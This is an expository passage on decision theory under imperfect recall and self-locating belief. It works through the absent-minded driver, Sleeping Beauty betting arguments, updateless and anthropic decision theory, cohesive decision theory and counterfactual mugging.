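3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p) = 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p²

This is largest at p = 1/3, where it equals 1.8, compared with 1.6 for his original plan. He therefore wants to change the plan, although his tastes and information have not changed since he was in the bar. But a driver who continues with probability 1/3 at every junction gets only 1 on average, a quarter less than with the original plan.

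The new rule isn't stable either. A driver who follows it reaches the second junction less often, so his credence in being at the first rises to 3/4, and he would then prefer p = 1/2. He would stick with his rule only if it were p = 4/9. That rule is worth 32/27, or about 1.19, so it is worse than the plan he made in the bar.

The error becomes visible if we multiply his calculation by 5/3, the number of junctions he can expect to see on a trip, which gives V(p) + 2/3 × (4 − 3p). V(p) already covers the whole trip, including the second junction, so the other term counts the results of the second junction again. This happens because his credences and his assumption that the new rule applies at both junctions each allow for the possibility that he meets two.

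### Revising only the present choice

Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied that a driver at one junction decides only what he does at that junction. Although he will reason the same way at the other junction, he should take his behaviour there as given when he decides whether to continue at this one.

Suppose he expects to continue with probability 2/3 at any other junction. If he exits now, he gets 0 at the first junction and 4 at the second, for an average of 2/5 × 4 = 8/5. If he continues from the first junction, he will exit at the second with probability 1/3 and reach the motel with probability 2/3, which is worth 4/3 + 2/3 = 2. If he continues from the second, he gets 1. Continuing therefore also averages 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5. He is indifferent, so he has no reason to abandon the plan.

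This is not a coincidence of the numbers. If the driver continues with probability p elsewhere, the advantage of continuing over exiting here is

(4 − 6p) / (1 + p)

The numerator is the slope of V(p), and the denominator is the expected number of junctions. At the best plan the slope is zero, so the advantage is too. Piccione and Rubinstein had described this approach themselves and proved that the best plan passes the test in any problem of this kind.

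It passes only with the right credences. A double halver keeps the odds between whole trips and divides each trip's share among its junctions. Under the best plan, one trip in three ends at the first junction and the other two reach both, so his credence in being at the first is 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 2/3. If he revises only the present choice, continuing is worth 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 1 = 5/3 and exiting is worth 4/3, so he would abandon the plan and drive on, because his credences give the second junction too little weight. If he instead assumes that he makes the same choice at both junctions, he evaluates V(p), since every trip reaches a junction, and he keeps the plan's 2/3 probability of continuing.

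Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern pointed out another odd consequence of thirding. The driver values the plan at 4/3 in the bar but at 8/5 at a junction. At a junction he would therefore refuse an offer of 4/3 to end the trip, even though he would have thought it fair before he left. Under double halving the two values are equal.

Several economists proposed other models in which the driver keeps his plan. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, did not think any of them settled the matter. They asked why the driver should treat a change of action as a single event when he knows he may face identical circumstances again. Itzhak Gilboa treated the driver as two independent agents, either of whom may come first. One equilibrium of this game matches the best plan. In another, one agent exits and the other continues, which pays 2 on average, more than any absent-minded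 driver can achieve.

Battigalli (1997) lets a player revise only his present act and his behaviour in situations that his plan would never lead to. This restriction also rules out the change of plan in the match-nature game, where a player who saw nature move left wanted to change both her present move and her later guess. Battigalli asks how she could plan to change that guess if she will not know, when she makes it, that she has departed from her plan. Piccione and Rubinstein reply that an order can be easier to pass on than the reasons for it. For example, an officer who cannot describe the enemy's position to the artillery may still be able to tell it to fire. How much an agent can revise at once therefore depends on the agent, and the usual description of a game does not specify it.

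They also describe a version that bears on reflective consistency, in which the driver has a program that computes the rational rule for any problem of this form. At each junction, after the program prints its answer, he can either follow it or erase the program and install a fixed probability of continuing. If the program prints 2/3, and he assumes that he followed it at any earlier junction, he calculates an expected payoff of 1.8 for installing 1/3 and 1.6 for following the program. It therefore seems rational for him to erase the program that computes the rational rule.

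But the offer to erase the program changes the problem, because it lets the driver treat the two junctions differently. Suppose he erases the program and installs 1/3 with probability r each time the question appears. The trip is then worth 4/3 + r/3 − 2r²/3, which is largest at r = 1/4, where it equals 1.375. The best plan he could make at the bar therefore includes sometimes erasing the program, so his wish to erase it at a junction is not evidence that the two standpoints conflict. He does worse than the original plan if he erases it more than half the time, and the trip is worth only 1 if he erases it every time.

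### Sleeping Beauty's bets

In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, with no memory of Monday. When she wakes, thirders say her credence in heads should be 1/3, because only a third of her expected awakenings follow heads. Halfers say it should stay at 1/2, because she was certain to wake either way.

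In *Putting a Value on Beauty* (2010), Briggs describes a series of bets that guarantees a loss for anyone who holds one combination of views. On Sunday a bookmaker offers Beauty a bet that wins 15 on heads and loses 15 on tails. Each time she wakes, he offers her another that loses 20 on heads and wins 5 on tails. He adds a few pennies to every bet so that she has a reason to accept when she would otherwise expect to break even.

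On Sunday she accepts the first bet for the pennies. If she is a thirder who follows EDT, she assumes on waking that accepting now means she also accepts on any other awakening. The waking bet is then worth 1/3 × (−20) + 2/3 × (5 + 5) = 0, so she again accepts for the pennies. In total she loses about 5 whether the coin landed heads (15 − 20) or tails (−15 + 5 + 5).

*A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer 2015) describes a mirror image of this case, which Christopher Hitchcock had found earlier. The Sunday bet wins 15 on tails and loses 15 on heads, and the waking bet wins 10 on heads and loses 10 on tails. A halfer who follows CDT considers only the bet in front of her, which breaks even at a credence of 1/2, so she accepts every time if a few pennies are added. On heads she loses 15 and wins 10, and on tails she wins 15 and loses 10 twice,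 so she loses about 5 either way.

| Beauty's views | How much she weights tails against heads | Value of Briggs's waking bet | Value of Hitchcock's waking bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirding with CDT | 2 to 1 | −3.33 | −3.33 |
| Thirding with EDT | 4 to 1 | 0, accepts for the pennies | −10 |
| Halving with CDT | 1 to 1 | −7.50 | 0, accepts for the pennies |
| Halving with EDT | 2 to 1 | −5 | −5 |

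Judged on Sunday, before the experiment begins, a bet offered at each awakening will be made once if the coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, so its tails payoff should get twice the weight. Thirders who use causal decision theory (CDT) and halvers who use evidential decision theory (EDT) both give it that weight. Thirders who use EDT count the second awakening twice, once in the probability and once in the payoff, while halvers who use CDT don't count it at all.

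Briggs proves a general result from this. Suppose that world w contains N(w) awakenings and that a bet pays X(w) each time Beauty accepts it. Thirders who follow CDT and halfers who follow EDT both accept exactly when

Σ P(w) × N(w) × X(w) > 0

where P(w) is the probability she held on Sunday. The left side is the bet's expected total by Sunday's reckoning. Every bet she accepts therefore has a positive expected total by a single set of probabilities, and bets of that kind cannot add up to a loss in every world.

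Piccione and Rubinstein had already noticed the halfer's weakness in 1997, in a problem with the same structure. A player stops once in one world and twice in another, and the two worlds are equally likely. At every stop she can take a bet that wins $1.10 in the first world and loses $1 in the second. A halfer who considers only the present bet accepts it every time and loses 45 cents on average.

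Halfers also disagree about what Beauty should believe if someone tells her that it is Monday. Under SSA with all her awakenings in the reference class, the news raises her credence in heads to 2/3, because a random awakening is certain to fall on Monday after heads but has only a 1/2 chance of doing so after tails. Kai Draper and Joel Pust showed that this shift exposes her to a sure loss whichever decision theory she follows. For example, on Sunday she might pay 15 for a ticket worth 30 if the coin lands tails, and on Monday, after hearing the day, pay 20 for a ticket worth 30 if it lands heads. She pays 35 and collects 30 either way. A double halver avoids this loss because her credence stays at 1/2 when she hears the day.

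These arguments work only if the bookmaker knows no more than Beauty does. In Hitchcock's example, a bookmaker sells a thirder a ticket on heads for 15 on Sunday and a ticket on tails for 20 on Monday, but offers nothing on Tuesday. The winning ticket pays 30, so she loses 5 either way. He can do this only because he knows which day it is. If he offered the tails ticket at every awakening, she would gain 5 when the coin landed tails. She could also infer from his offer that it was Monday, and then she would refuse it. In the bets that Hitchcock and Briggs themselves use to guarantee a loss, the bookmaker could take the same drug as Beauty and still make every offer.

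Neither case shows by itself that Beauty is irrational. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* grants that a bookmaker can trap her into a loss but denies that this makes her irrational, at least if she is a halfer. However, Beauty existed on Sunday and could foresee the loss by the standards she held then, which is not true of everyone who faces such bets.

### Green rooms and donors

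The same conflict arises when the copies exist side by side. In *Outlawing Anthropics* (2009), Yudkowsky imagines that an experimenter makes 20 copies of you. If a coin lands heads, 18 copies wake in green rooms and 2 in red rooms. If it lands tails, the numbers are reversed. The experimenter asks every copy in a green room to approve a transfer that gives $1 to each copy in a green room and takes $3 from each copy in a red room. The transfer happens only if they all agree.

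On heads the copies together gain 18 − 6 = $12, and on tails they lose 54 − 2 = $52. Before the experiment, you would value a policy of saying yes at 1/2 × 12 − 1/2 × 52 = −$20. You then wake in a green room, which is nine times as likely on heads as on tails, so your credence in heads rises to 90 percent. If you assume that the others in green rooms will answer as you do, saying yes is now worth 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 52 = +$5.60.

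SSA with all 20 copies in the reference class gives a 90 percent credence in heads, and so does SIA, because both worlds contain 20 copies. The copy's mistake is to combine that credence with the full payoff. Her credence is high because many copies are in green rooms on heads, but those copies make only one joint decision, and each counts the whole payoff as her own. If she counts only her share of the decision, which is 1/18 on heads and 1/2 on tails, saying yes is worth 0.9 × 12/18 − 0.1 × 52/2 = −$2. That is the −$20 from beforehand divided by 10, the expected number of copies in green rooms. Armstrong's anthropic decision theory also recommends refusing, without assigning the copy any credence about which room she is in.

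A reader with the username Psy-Kosh devised a version of the problem without copies or the creation of observers. Ten people wait in separate rooms while someone tosses a coin. On tails, nine of them become deciders, and on heads, one does. Each decider learns that she is one and must say yea or nay without talking to the others. If all the deciders say yea, a charity receives $1,000 on tails and $100 on heads. If they all say nay, it receives $700 either way, and if they disagree, it receives nothing.

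Before the toss, all ten would agree to say nay, because yea is worth only 1/2 × 1,000 + 1/2 × 100 = $550. A person who learns that she is a decider should be 90 percent confident of tails. If she assumes that the others will answer as she does, yea seems worth 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 100 = $910, and she regrets the agreement.

A theory of self-location isn't responsible for this, because all ten people exist however the coin lands, they know who they are, and the update to 90 percent is ordinary conditionalization. We can find the mistake by dividing the plan's value, from one person's point of view, between the cases where she is a decider and those where she is not.

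| Case for one of the ten people | Contribution of yea | Contribution of nay |
|---|---|---|
| She is a decider | 0.45 × 1,000 + 0.05 × 100 = $455 | 0.50 × 700 = $350 |
| She is not a decider | 0.05 × 1,000 + 0.45 × 100 = $95 | 0.50 × 700 = $350 |
| Total | $550 | $700 |

A decider who concludes that she should say yea considers only the top row. But she has assumed that everyone reasons as she does, so the same argument also leads the deciders to say yea when they are other people. Considering only the top row would be right if her reasoning affected the donation only when she was a decider. Her reasoning therefore violates the second condition for the standpoints to agree, which is that an act chosen on the basis of some information affects payoffs only in the worlds where the agent receives that information.

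Paul Christiano describes an everyday version in *EDT with updating double counts* (2021). Someone offers you a bet on a mathematical statement that you think is 50 percent likely to be true. Your calculator, which is right 99 percent of the time, returns "true", so you should bet at odds of up to 99 to 1. But suppose there are many copies of you whose calculators fail independently, and you care about their total winnings. If the statement is true, 99 percent of the copies see "true", make the same bet as you and win. If it is false, only 1 percent see "true" and lose the bet. An evidential decision theorist who has already updated to 99 to 1 multiplies the payoffs by another 99 to 1 and will bet at 9,801 to 1.

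From the earlier standpoint, the extra factor is a mistake. If there are 100 copies, and each one who sees the answer "true" wins $1 or loses L, the policy of betting on that answer is worth 1/2 × 99 − 1/2 × L, so it pays only if L is below $99. The number of copies who see the answer already reflects the calculator's reliability, so the extra factor counts that reliability twice.

### What the pairing theorems establish

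Thirding with CDT and halving with EDT succeed in Beauty's case, and game theorists have worked out how far this extends to other games with one forgetful player. In any such game, the player applies thirding if her credence that she is at each point in the game is proportional to how often her plan would bring her there. She applies double halving if she keeps the original odds between the complete histories in which she has her present information at least once.

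A plan is then stable for a causal decision theorist with thirding credences if she would never gain by changing only her present act. It is stable for an evidential decision theorist with double-halving credences if she would never gain by changing what she does whenever she has her present information. In both tests, she assumes that she follows the plan whenever she has different information.

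*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) restates and proves a result from Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022). Every plan that is best beforehand is stable under EDT with double halving, and every plan that is stable in that sense is also stable under CDT with thirding. The reason is the same as in the driver's case. With thirding, the causal decision theorist's gain from an act is the slope of the plan's value in the direction of that act, divided by the number of times she can expect to face the choice. No available direction slopes upwards at the best plan, so no act offers her a gain.

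Neither implication holds in reverse. *Imperfect-Recall Games*, by Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, extends the highway to three junctions, where the third exit pays 6 and everything else pays 0. A driver who plans always to exit gets 0. If he follows CDT, he has no reason to change, because if he drove on once, he would exit at the next junction and still get 0. An evidential decision theorist would change the plan, since any plan that sometimes continues and sometimes exits has a positive expected payoff. The best plan continues with probability 2/3 at each junction and has an expected payoff of 8/9.

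EDT with double halving can also leave a player with a plan that isn't the best one. Suppose a player chooses left or right, forgets which, and chooses again. Two lefts pay 1, two rights pay 2, and one of each pays nothing. A player who plans left both times cannot gain by changing either choice alone, so the plan is stable under both theories. It would still be stable if two rights paid any amount more than 2.

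In the green rooms case, combining SIA with CDT can sustain a policy that loses money on average when judged beforehand, even though this pairing is supposed to be safe. Suppose a copy who reasons this way expects all the others in green rooms to say yes. Her refusal would cancel the transfer. She is 90 percent confident that this would forfeit a gain of $12 and 10 percent confident that it would prevent a loss of $52, so she calculates, without double-counting, that saying yes is worth $5.60. Unanimous approval is therefore stable, although it is worth −$20 beforehand. Unanimous refusal, which is worth $0, is also stable.

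Someone who follows the best plan will therefore never find a reason to leave it under either pairing, but someone who applies a pairing starting from whatever she expects herself to do may settle on a much worse plan. Immunity to sure loss doesn't prevent this, because a plan can be poor without losing in every world. The two pairings can differ only when a state of information repeats within a single history, as it does for the driver and Beauty.

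With several players, the pairings also differ in whether a stable outcome must exist. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, show that a stable outcome always exists if each player revises only the present act. Tewolde, Zhang and their co-authors describe a penalty shoot-out with a forgetful kicker in which no outcome is stable under EDT.

All these results judge a plan by its value before the game starts. The full version of *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) defends this standard for teams and AI systems on the ground that such an agent should care about how its acts affect the whole game. The standard also has a technical advantage when a plan never brings the player to some state of information, because what she would do there does not affect the plan's value beforehand. To judge those acts from the later standpoint, she would need credences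 for a situation that her plan makes impossible.

### Beliefs fitted to the plan

If the right credences let a causal decision theorist keep her plan when she has copies, the same method might help her in Newcomb's problem, even though she has no copies there. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) explores an old suggestion that the player should suspect she is a simulation. The predictor might make its forecast by simulating her, and she could not tell whether she was the simulation or the real player.

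Suppose the predictor is right 75 percent of the time. It could achieve this accuracy by tossing a coin. On heads, it fills the opaque box at random. On tails, it simulates the player and fills the box if the simulation takes only that box. There is one player on heads and two on tails, the real one and the simulation, just as Beauty wakes once on heads and twice on tails. A thirder is therefore 1/3 confident that she is the simulation.

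If she is a simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put in $1 million, and if she is real, it costs her $1,000. Even counting only what her choice causes, one-boxing is therefore better by 1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $1,000, or about $332,667. Beforehand, a one-boxer expects $750,000 and a two-boxer $251,000. The difference of $499,000 is $332,667 multiplied by 1.5, the expected number of times she makes the choice.

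Cooper and her co-authors then ask when this works in general, since the responses of other people and predictors may depend on the player's policy in complicated ways. If each dependence could be produced by some number of independent simulations of the player, the best plan is always stable for a causal decision theorist with thirding credences about which simulation she might be. This condition requires the probability of each response to be a polynomial in the probabilities in the player's policy, with no negative coefficients. They extend the result to any dependence that changes smoothly with her policy by giving her a more elaborate set of beliefs.

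One of their examples concerns twins, Dorothea and Theodora, whom the police have caught robbing a bank. Each can stay silent or testify against the other. Theodora decides twice, with a drug that erases her memory in between, and protects Dorothea only if she stays silent both times. Dorothea gets 2 if she herself testifies, plus 3 if Theodora protects her. She thinks that if she stays silent with probability p, Theodora does so on each occasion with probability

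F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − 4p³/3

Theodora would behave in exactly this way if, on each occasion, she simulated Dorothea three times, copied the majority with probability 5/6 and did the opposite with probability 1/6. There would then be six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea is 6/7 confident that she is a simulation. Given that credence, a causal decision theorist has three stable policies. She can always testify (worth about 2.08), stay silent with probability 0.36 (about 1.68), or stay silent with probability 0.88 (about 2.19). Judged beforehand, the third is the best of all her possible policies and the second is the worst. As in the earlier theorems, the best policy is consistent with her beliefs, but they don't ensure that she will choose it.

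The method fails for some problems in which a tiny change of policy makes someone's response jump suddenly. For example, a predictor might reward only players who are certain to take one box. Cooper and her colleagues show that in some problems with such jumps, no reasonable theory of self-locating belief will always make CDT compatible with the best plan. They also require the acts at different moments to be independent random draws.

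Even where the method works, it is doubtful that these are beliefs in the ordinary sense. Theodora runs no simulations, and Dorothea adopts 6/7 because it leads to the right choice. A model in which Theodora ran extra simulations and ignored their results would give a different figure but the same stable policies. The simulated player must also care about money that only the real player can spend. Conitzer's *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* considers whether we can settle what Beauty should believe by checking which beliefs lead to sensible acts. This check cannot settle the question if several sets of beliefs support the same acts.

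### Copies that differ, and copies that disagree

In the theorems, a choice is evidence only about other choices made with exactly the same information. Conitzer's sure loss relies on this restriction. Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday and forgets Monday as before. One fair coin determines whether her Monday room is white or black, and another determines whether her Tuesday room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's.

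Before the experiment, Beauty can pay 20 for a ticket that pays 42 if the Tuesday room is grey. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, she can pay 24 for a ticket that pays 33 if the second coin came up "opposite". If the Tuesday room is grey, she buys one ticket of each kind, spends 44 and collects 42. If it is not, she buys one of the first kind and two of the second, spends 68 and collects 66, so she loses 2 either way.

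When she wakes in a white room, three equally likely possibilities remain: it is Monday and tomorrow's room will be grey, it is Monday and tomorrow's will be black, or it is Tuesday and yesterday's was black. Halfers and thirders agree on this, because each remaining world contains exactly one white awakening. The second coin therefore came up "opposite" with probability 2/3, and the ticket is worth 22, so a causal decision theorist refuses to pay 24 for it.

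An evidential decision theorist reasons that the colour of the room doesn't affect her decision, so if she buys in the white room, she also buys in the black one. She gains 9 twice if the coin came up "opposite" and loses 24 otherwise, for an expected gain of 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4. She therefore buys, although beforehand the policy of buying in both rooms is worth 1/2 × 18 − 1/2 × 24 = −3. Like Psy-Kosh's decider, she makes the mistake of leaving out a world that her choice also affects. In that world, a black Monday is followed by a grey Tuesday and buying loses money, but she ignores it because seeing a white room rules it out.

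Halving normally protects an evidential decision theorist because it leaves the number of awakenings out of the probabilities, and she counts it in the payoffs instead. Here she never sees the same colour twice in one world, so halving has no repeated awakenings to leave out. She still doubles the payoff because she treats her choices in the two awakenings as correlated, so she counts the other awakening one time too many.

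Beauty could avoid the sure loss by treating her choice in a white room as no evidence about her choice in a black one. Conitzer finds this unreasonable, because if you see Kim treat the person on her left kindly, you also expect her to be kind to the person on her right. One could stipulate that separate parts of Beauty's brain handle white and black rooms, but one could equally stipulate that the colour doesn't influence her decisions, and then she faces the sure loss again. She still faces it if she is only 99 percent sure that the colour makes no difference.

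Memory loss isn't essential either. Conitzer replaces the white and black awakenings with two women who think alike, share a bank account and cannot talk to each other. If both follow EDT, they buy the same tickets and are sure to lose money overall. He grants that a joint loss by two people is weaker evidence of irrationality than a loss by one, though these two want exactly the same thing.

DiGiovanni uses an example with red jackets to show the opposite danger, that copies may not choose alike. Suppose ten people can tell themselves apart only by their jackets. A fair coin is tossed, and one person gets a red jacket on heads, while nine do on tails. Each person in red may take a bet that wins C on heads and loses 1 on tails. Before the toss, the policy of taking the bet has an expected total of 1/2 × C − 1/2 × 9, so it is a bad policy if C is below 9.

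Someone who uses SSA with the minimal reference class does not update when she sees her red jacket, because both worlds contain a person in red. If she is sure that all the others in red choose as she does, EDT gives her the right answer, because she multiplies the loss on tails by nine. If she thinks their choices are independent of hers, she leaves the others out of both her credence and the payoff. She then values the bet at 1/2 × C − 1/2 × 1 and accepts whenever C is more than 1. With C at 5, she expects to gain 2, but the policy of accepting loses 2 on average.

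If she updates in the ordinary way, she is 90 percent confident of tails, and her own bet is worth 0.1 × C − 0.9. She accepts only if C is above 9, as she would have planned. If she also assumes that the others choose as she does, she multiplies the loss by nine again and refuses every bet with C below 81. An evidential decision theorist who wants her bets to match the plan must therefore know how closely the others' choices match hers to tell which rule for self-locating belief to use. A causal decision theorist who updates doesn't need this estimate here, because each person's bet pays the same whatever the others do.

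## Choosing the policy first

An agent can work out which policy is best from the earlier standpoint and then follow it, whatever she has learned since. Decision theorists call this updateless choice. She never asks which copy she is, so she does not need a rule for self-locating belief. The two standpoints no longer conflict because she does not use the later one to judge her acts.

Wei Dai (2009) proposed the best-known version, later called updateless decision theory, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. He asks the reader to imagine being a computer program that knows its own source code, receives a string containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output. The same program may be running in several places, including inside a predictor's simulation, and it returns the same output for a given input in all of them. Dai therefore treats choosing an output as choosing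 it for all these places at once.

In Dai's first version, the program chooses an output only for the input it has received. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out a later version, in which the agent chooses a whole policy:

1. She fixes a prior over the ways the world might go and assigns a utility to each.
2. For every policy f, she calculates EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E). Here E runs over the possible histories of the world, and M(f, E) is the probability of E if she follows f.
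3. She finds the policy with the highest score. Whenever she receives an input, she does what that policy prescribes for it.

The later version helps when copies need to act differently. Suppose two copies receive the numbers 1 and 2, and they win a prize only if one presses a red button and the other a blue one. If each looks for the best button for her own number, they may reason alike and press the same button. They win if they look for the best policy instead, because they both arrive at the same one, such as "red for 1, blue for 2".

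This agent still responds to evidence, since a policy can prescribe different acts for different inputs. In one of Dai's examples, an urn holds five red balls and five white ones, and the program must forecast the colour of each ball drawn. Its forecasts are scored with the logarithmic rule, which is a proper scoring rule. If the first ball is red, four of the remaining nine are red, so the policy with the best average score gives red a probability of 4/9 on the next draw. A Bayesian who updates gives the same forecast. Dai's program can ignore worlds that its output for the present input doesn't affect, but it never sets any world's probability to zero.

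The choice between SSA and SIA then makes no difference to what she does, because the formula contains the probabilities of whole histories and the value of what happens in them, but no probability that she is one copy rather than another. *Another attempt to explain UDT* describes the idea as acting as if you were all your copies at once. A follower of SSA and a follower of SIA may still disagree about how likely a coin is to have landed heads, but they choose the same policy if they start from the coin's known chance and want the same things.

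### A coupon for one person or two

Armstrong derives a similar theory from principles of consistent choice. His anthropic decision theory uses only what followers of SSA and SIA already agree on, such as the chance of each coin outcome and what each agent values.

In his incubator case, a fair coin determines whether there will be one person or two identical people in separate rooms. Each person can pay x for a coupon that is worth 1 if there are two people. Since the two are identical, either both buy or neither does.

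If they value the total winnings, buying is worth 2(1 − x) when there are two people and −x when there is one. The expected value is

1/2 × 2(1 − x) − 1/2 × x = 1 − 3x/2

so they should buy at any price below 2/3. Someone who gives all her winnings to a cause should do the same, because the cause receives two payments when there are two buyers. If they value the average instead, buying is worth only 1 − x when there are two people. The expected value is 1/2 × (1 − x) − 1/2 × x = 1/2 − x, and the break-even price is 1/2.

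A follower of SIA who thought only about her own coupon would pay the first figure, and a follower of SSA would pay the second. But Armstrong uses a probability of 1/2 for each world in both calculations. Someone who valued the total and put SIA's probability of 2/3 into the first formula would count the second person twice and pay up to 4/5.

He needs a different principle for each step beyond the simplest case. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, Beauty can do the calculation on Sunday and commit to the result. His first principle is that an agent can make such a commitment unless her later self forgets it or has different preferences. The people in the incubator had no earlier time at which to commit, so he adds that agents who face the same choices, with the same consequences and probabilities, should decide alike however their situation arose. He supports this by imagining that Beauty has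 also forgotten her life before the experiment. If someone offered to sell her those memories just for the time she needs to decide, it seems she should not pay.

Selfish people need a third principle because they do not share a goal, since each wants the money for herself. Under this principle, agents should decide alike in two problems if the same joint decisions are possible in both and each joint decision gives every agent the same utility in both. A causal decision theorist may object that this assumes a connection between decisions that do not cause each other. Armstrong replies that even such a theorist would want other people, including her own future copies, to follow the principle.

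How much a selfish person should pay depends on whom she counts as herself. Suppose the two possible people, Beauty and Snow White, are equally likely to be the only one created. If Beauty is what Armstrong calls physically selfish, she cares about nothing in a world where only Snow White exists. If she is psychologically selfish, she identifies with whoever exists in a one-person world, because that person has exactly her mind.

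| What Beauty values | Expected value of buying at price x | Break-even price |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's total winnings | 1 − 3x/2 | 2/3 |
| Everyone's average winnings | 1/2 − x | 1/2 |
| Her own winnings, physically selfish | 1/2 × (1 − x) − 1/4 × x = 1/2 − 3x/4 | 2/3 |
| Her own winnings, psychologically selfish | 1/2 × (1 − x) − 1/2 × x = 1/2 − x | 1/2 |

On this account, two people who offer different prices for the coupon may agree on every probability but want different things. Armstrong suggests that this explains why intuitions differ from case to case. People tend to assume that Beauty's awakenings share a goal, so betting at SIA's odds seems sensible. They tend to imagine the characters in other puzzles as selfish, and then the same odds seem absurd.

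Armstrong's example is Bostrom's presumptuous philosopher. Physicists are about to test whether the universe holds a trillion observers or a trillion trillion trillion. A philosopher who uses SIA tells them not to bother, and offers to bet on the larger universe at odds of a trillion trillion to one. Suppose the smaller universe contains one such philosopher and the larger one a trillion trillion. If he wants the largest total for all of them, the bet is reasonable, because a trillion trillion philosophers would win it in the larger universe and only one would lose it in the smaller. Armstrong says that a selfish philosopher should bet only at even odds. But by Armstrong's own calculation for the coupon, this is true only if the philosopher is psychologically selfish, and a physically selfish one would accept odds of a trillion trillion to one.

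### Agents who are not identical

The principles don't cover people who differ. For them, Armstrong introduces a linking, a restriction on the joint decisions that two agents can reach. A linking is self-confirming if it comes true whenever both agents believe it. Two identical people reason in the same way, so if they believe that they will decide alike, they do, and if they believe that they will make opposite decisions, they are wrong. An anthropic decision theorist accepts a self-confirming linking with anyone who would also accept it, and then maximizes expected utility assuming that the linking holds.

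For example, suppose two people serve the same cause, and each has an independent 50 percent chance of liking the coupon's colour enough to value it at 0.05 above what it pays. At prices below 2/3 both want to buy, and at prices above about 0.72 neither does, so they can assume that they will decide alike. Between those prices, that assumption would lead a person who likes the colour to buy and one who doesn't to refuse. Because their tastes may differ, acting on the assumption could make it false, and Armstrong concludes that neither should buy.

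Several linkings may be self-confirming in the same problem. Causal decision theorists accept one such linking when they assume that the other agent decides independently. If different linkings favour different people, the agents need a way to divide the gains, which the theory does not supply. For this part of his theory, Armstrong therefore claims only that agents who follow it can secure certain gains.

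### Binding and cohesive choice

Philosophers reached a similar theory by studying problems that involve no copies of the agent. Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010) starts from a case that Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne published in 2004. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10.

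Taking one more piece never turns a finite number of pieces into an infinite one, so Eve gains by accepting each piece, whatever she does about the others. She therefore accepts them all and ends with 1 − 10 = −9. If she could bind herself to stop after 100 pieces, she would have almost the whole apple and stay in Eden. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne keep standard decision theory and attribute Eve's loss to her situation. They conclude that the ability to bind oneself is valuable, and that lacking it is not a failure of rationality.

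Meacham rejects this defence because it changes the problem. If Eve can bind herself, she has extra options, and her success with them doesn't excuse a rule that leads to disaster without them. The excuse would work if every rule led to disaster, but he describes one that doesn't, called cohesive decision theory. Under this rule, an agent scores complete strategies by her initial credences and utilities, then performs the act that the best strategy prescribes. She does what she would have bound herself to do, even though she never made a commitment. In Eve's case no strategy is best, because accepting one more piece is always slightly better, so Meacham allows her to choose one that comes close enough.

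Another of his examples, taken from Arntzenius, shows how this rule can help an evidential decision theorist. The Yankees have a 90 percent chance of winning each of ten baseball games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the theorist whether she will win it. Whichever prediction she hears, betting on the Red Sox looks $1 better, so she always does and loses about $7 over the series. If she chooses her strategy before hearing the predictions, she always bets on the Yankees and gains about $7.

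Cohesive decision theory differs from Dai's theory in how it connects a strategy to its results. Meacham allows both causal and evidential versions. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem filled the boxes before the player was born. Her strategy could not have caused the prediction, so under the causal version she takes both boxes. Dai's agent takes one, because the prediction depends on the same calculation as the agent's choice. Meacham also offers a version that uses the agent's present utilities, so she need not act on tastes she no longer has.

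He admits that his rule has odd results of its own. A woman with a drinking problem enjoys the atmosphere of a bar but expects to give in and drink if she goes. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so the rule tells her to go, even though she doubts that she will follow the rest of the strategy.

Some people asked Meacham why an agent should act on her initial credences when she now has better ones. He answers that they are assuming that a reasonable act is one that maximizes expected utility by her present credences, which is what the two theories disagree about. He thinks we should judge a decision rule by whether its prescriptions seem right.

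### Counterfactual mugging

By that standard, the hardest case for updateless choice is the one in Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). A predictor you know to be honest tells you that it tossed a fair coin and got tails. It asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, the predictor would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay on tails.

Before the toss, the policy of paying is worth 1/2 × $10,000 − 1/2 × $100 = $4,950, and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. After the toss, paying costs $100 and earns nothing. Nesov rules out several easy reasons to pay by stipulating that you will never meet the predictor again, that you had not heard of the game before the toss, and that almost no branch of the universe contains a version of you for whom the coin landed heads.

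The case for paying starts from what you would want if the coin had landed heads. One reader of Nesov's essay imagines the predictor saying that it would have given you $10,000 if it had not foreseen that you would refuse to pay on tails. You would then wish you were someone who pays on tails, and being that person requires paying when tails comes up.

A symmetrical version strengthens this argument. Suppose the predictor asks you for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and then gives you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid had the coin landed the other way. If you always pay, you gain $9,900 however the coin lands, and if you always refuse, you get nothing. Always paying leaves you better off in the actual world, so you can favor that policy without caring about a world you know is not actual.

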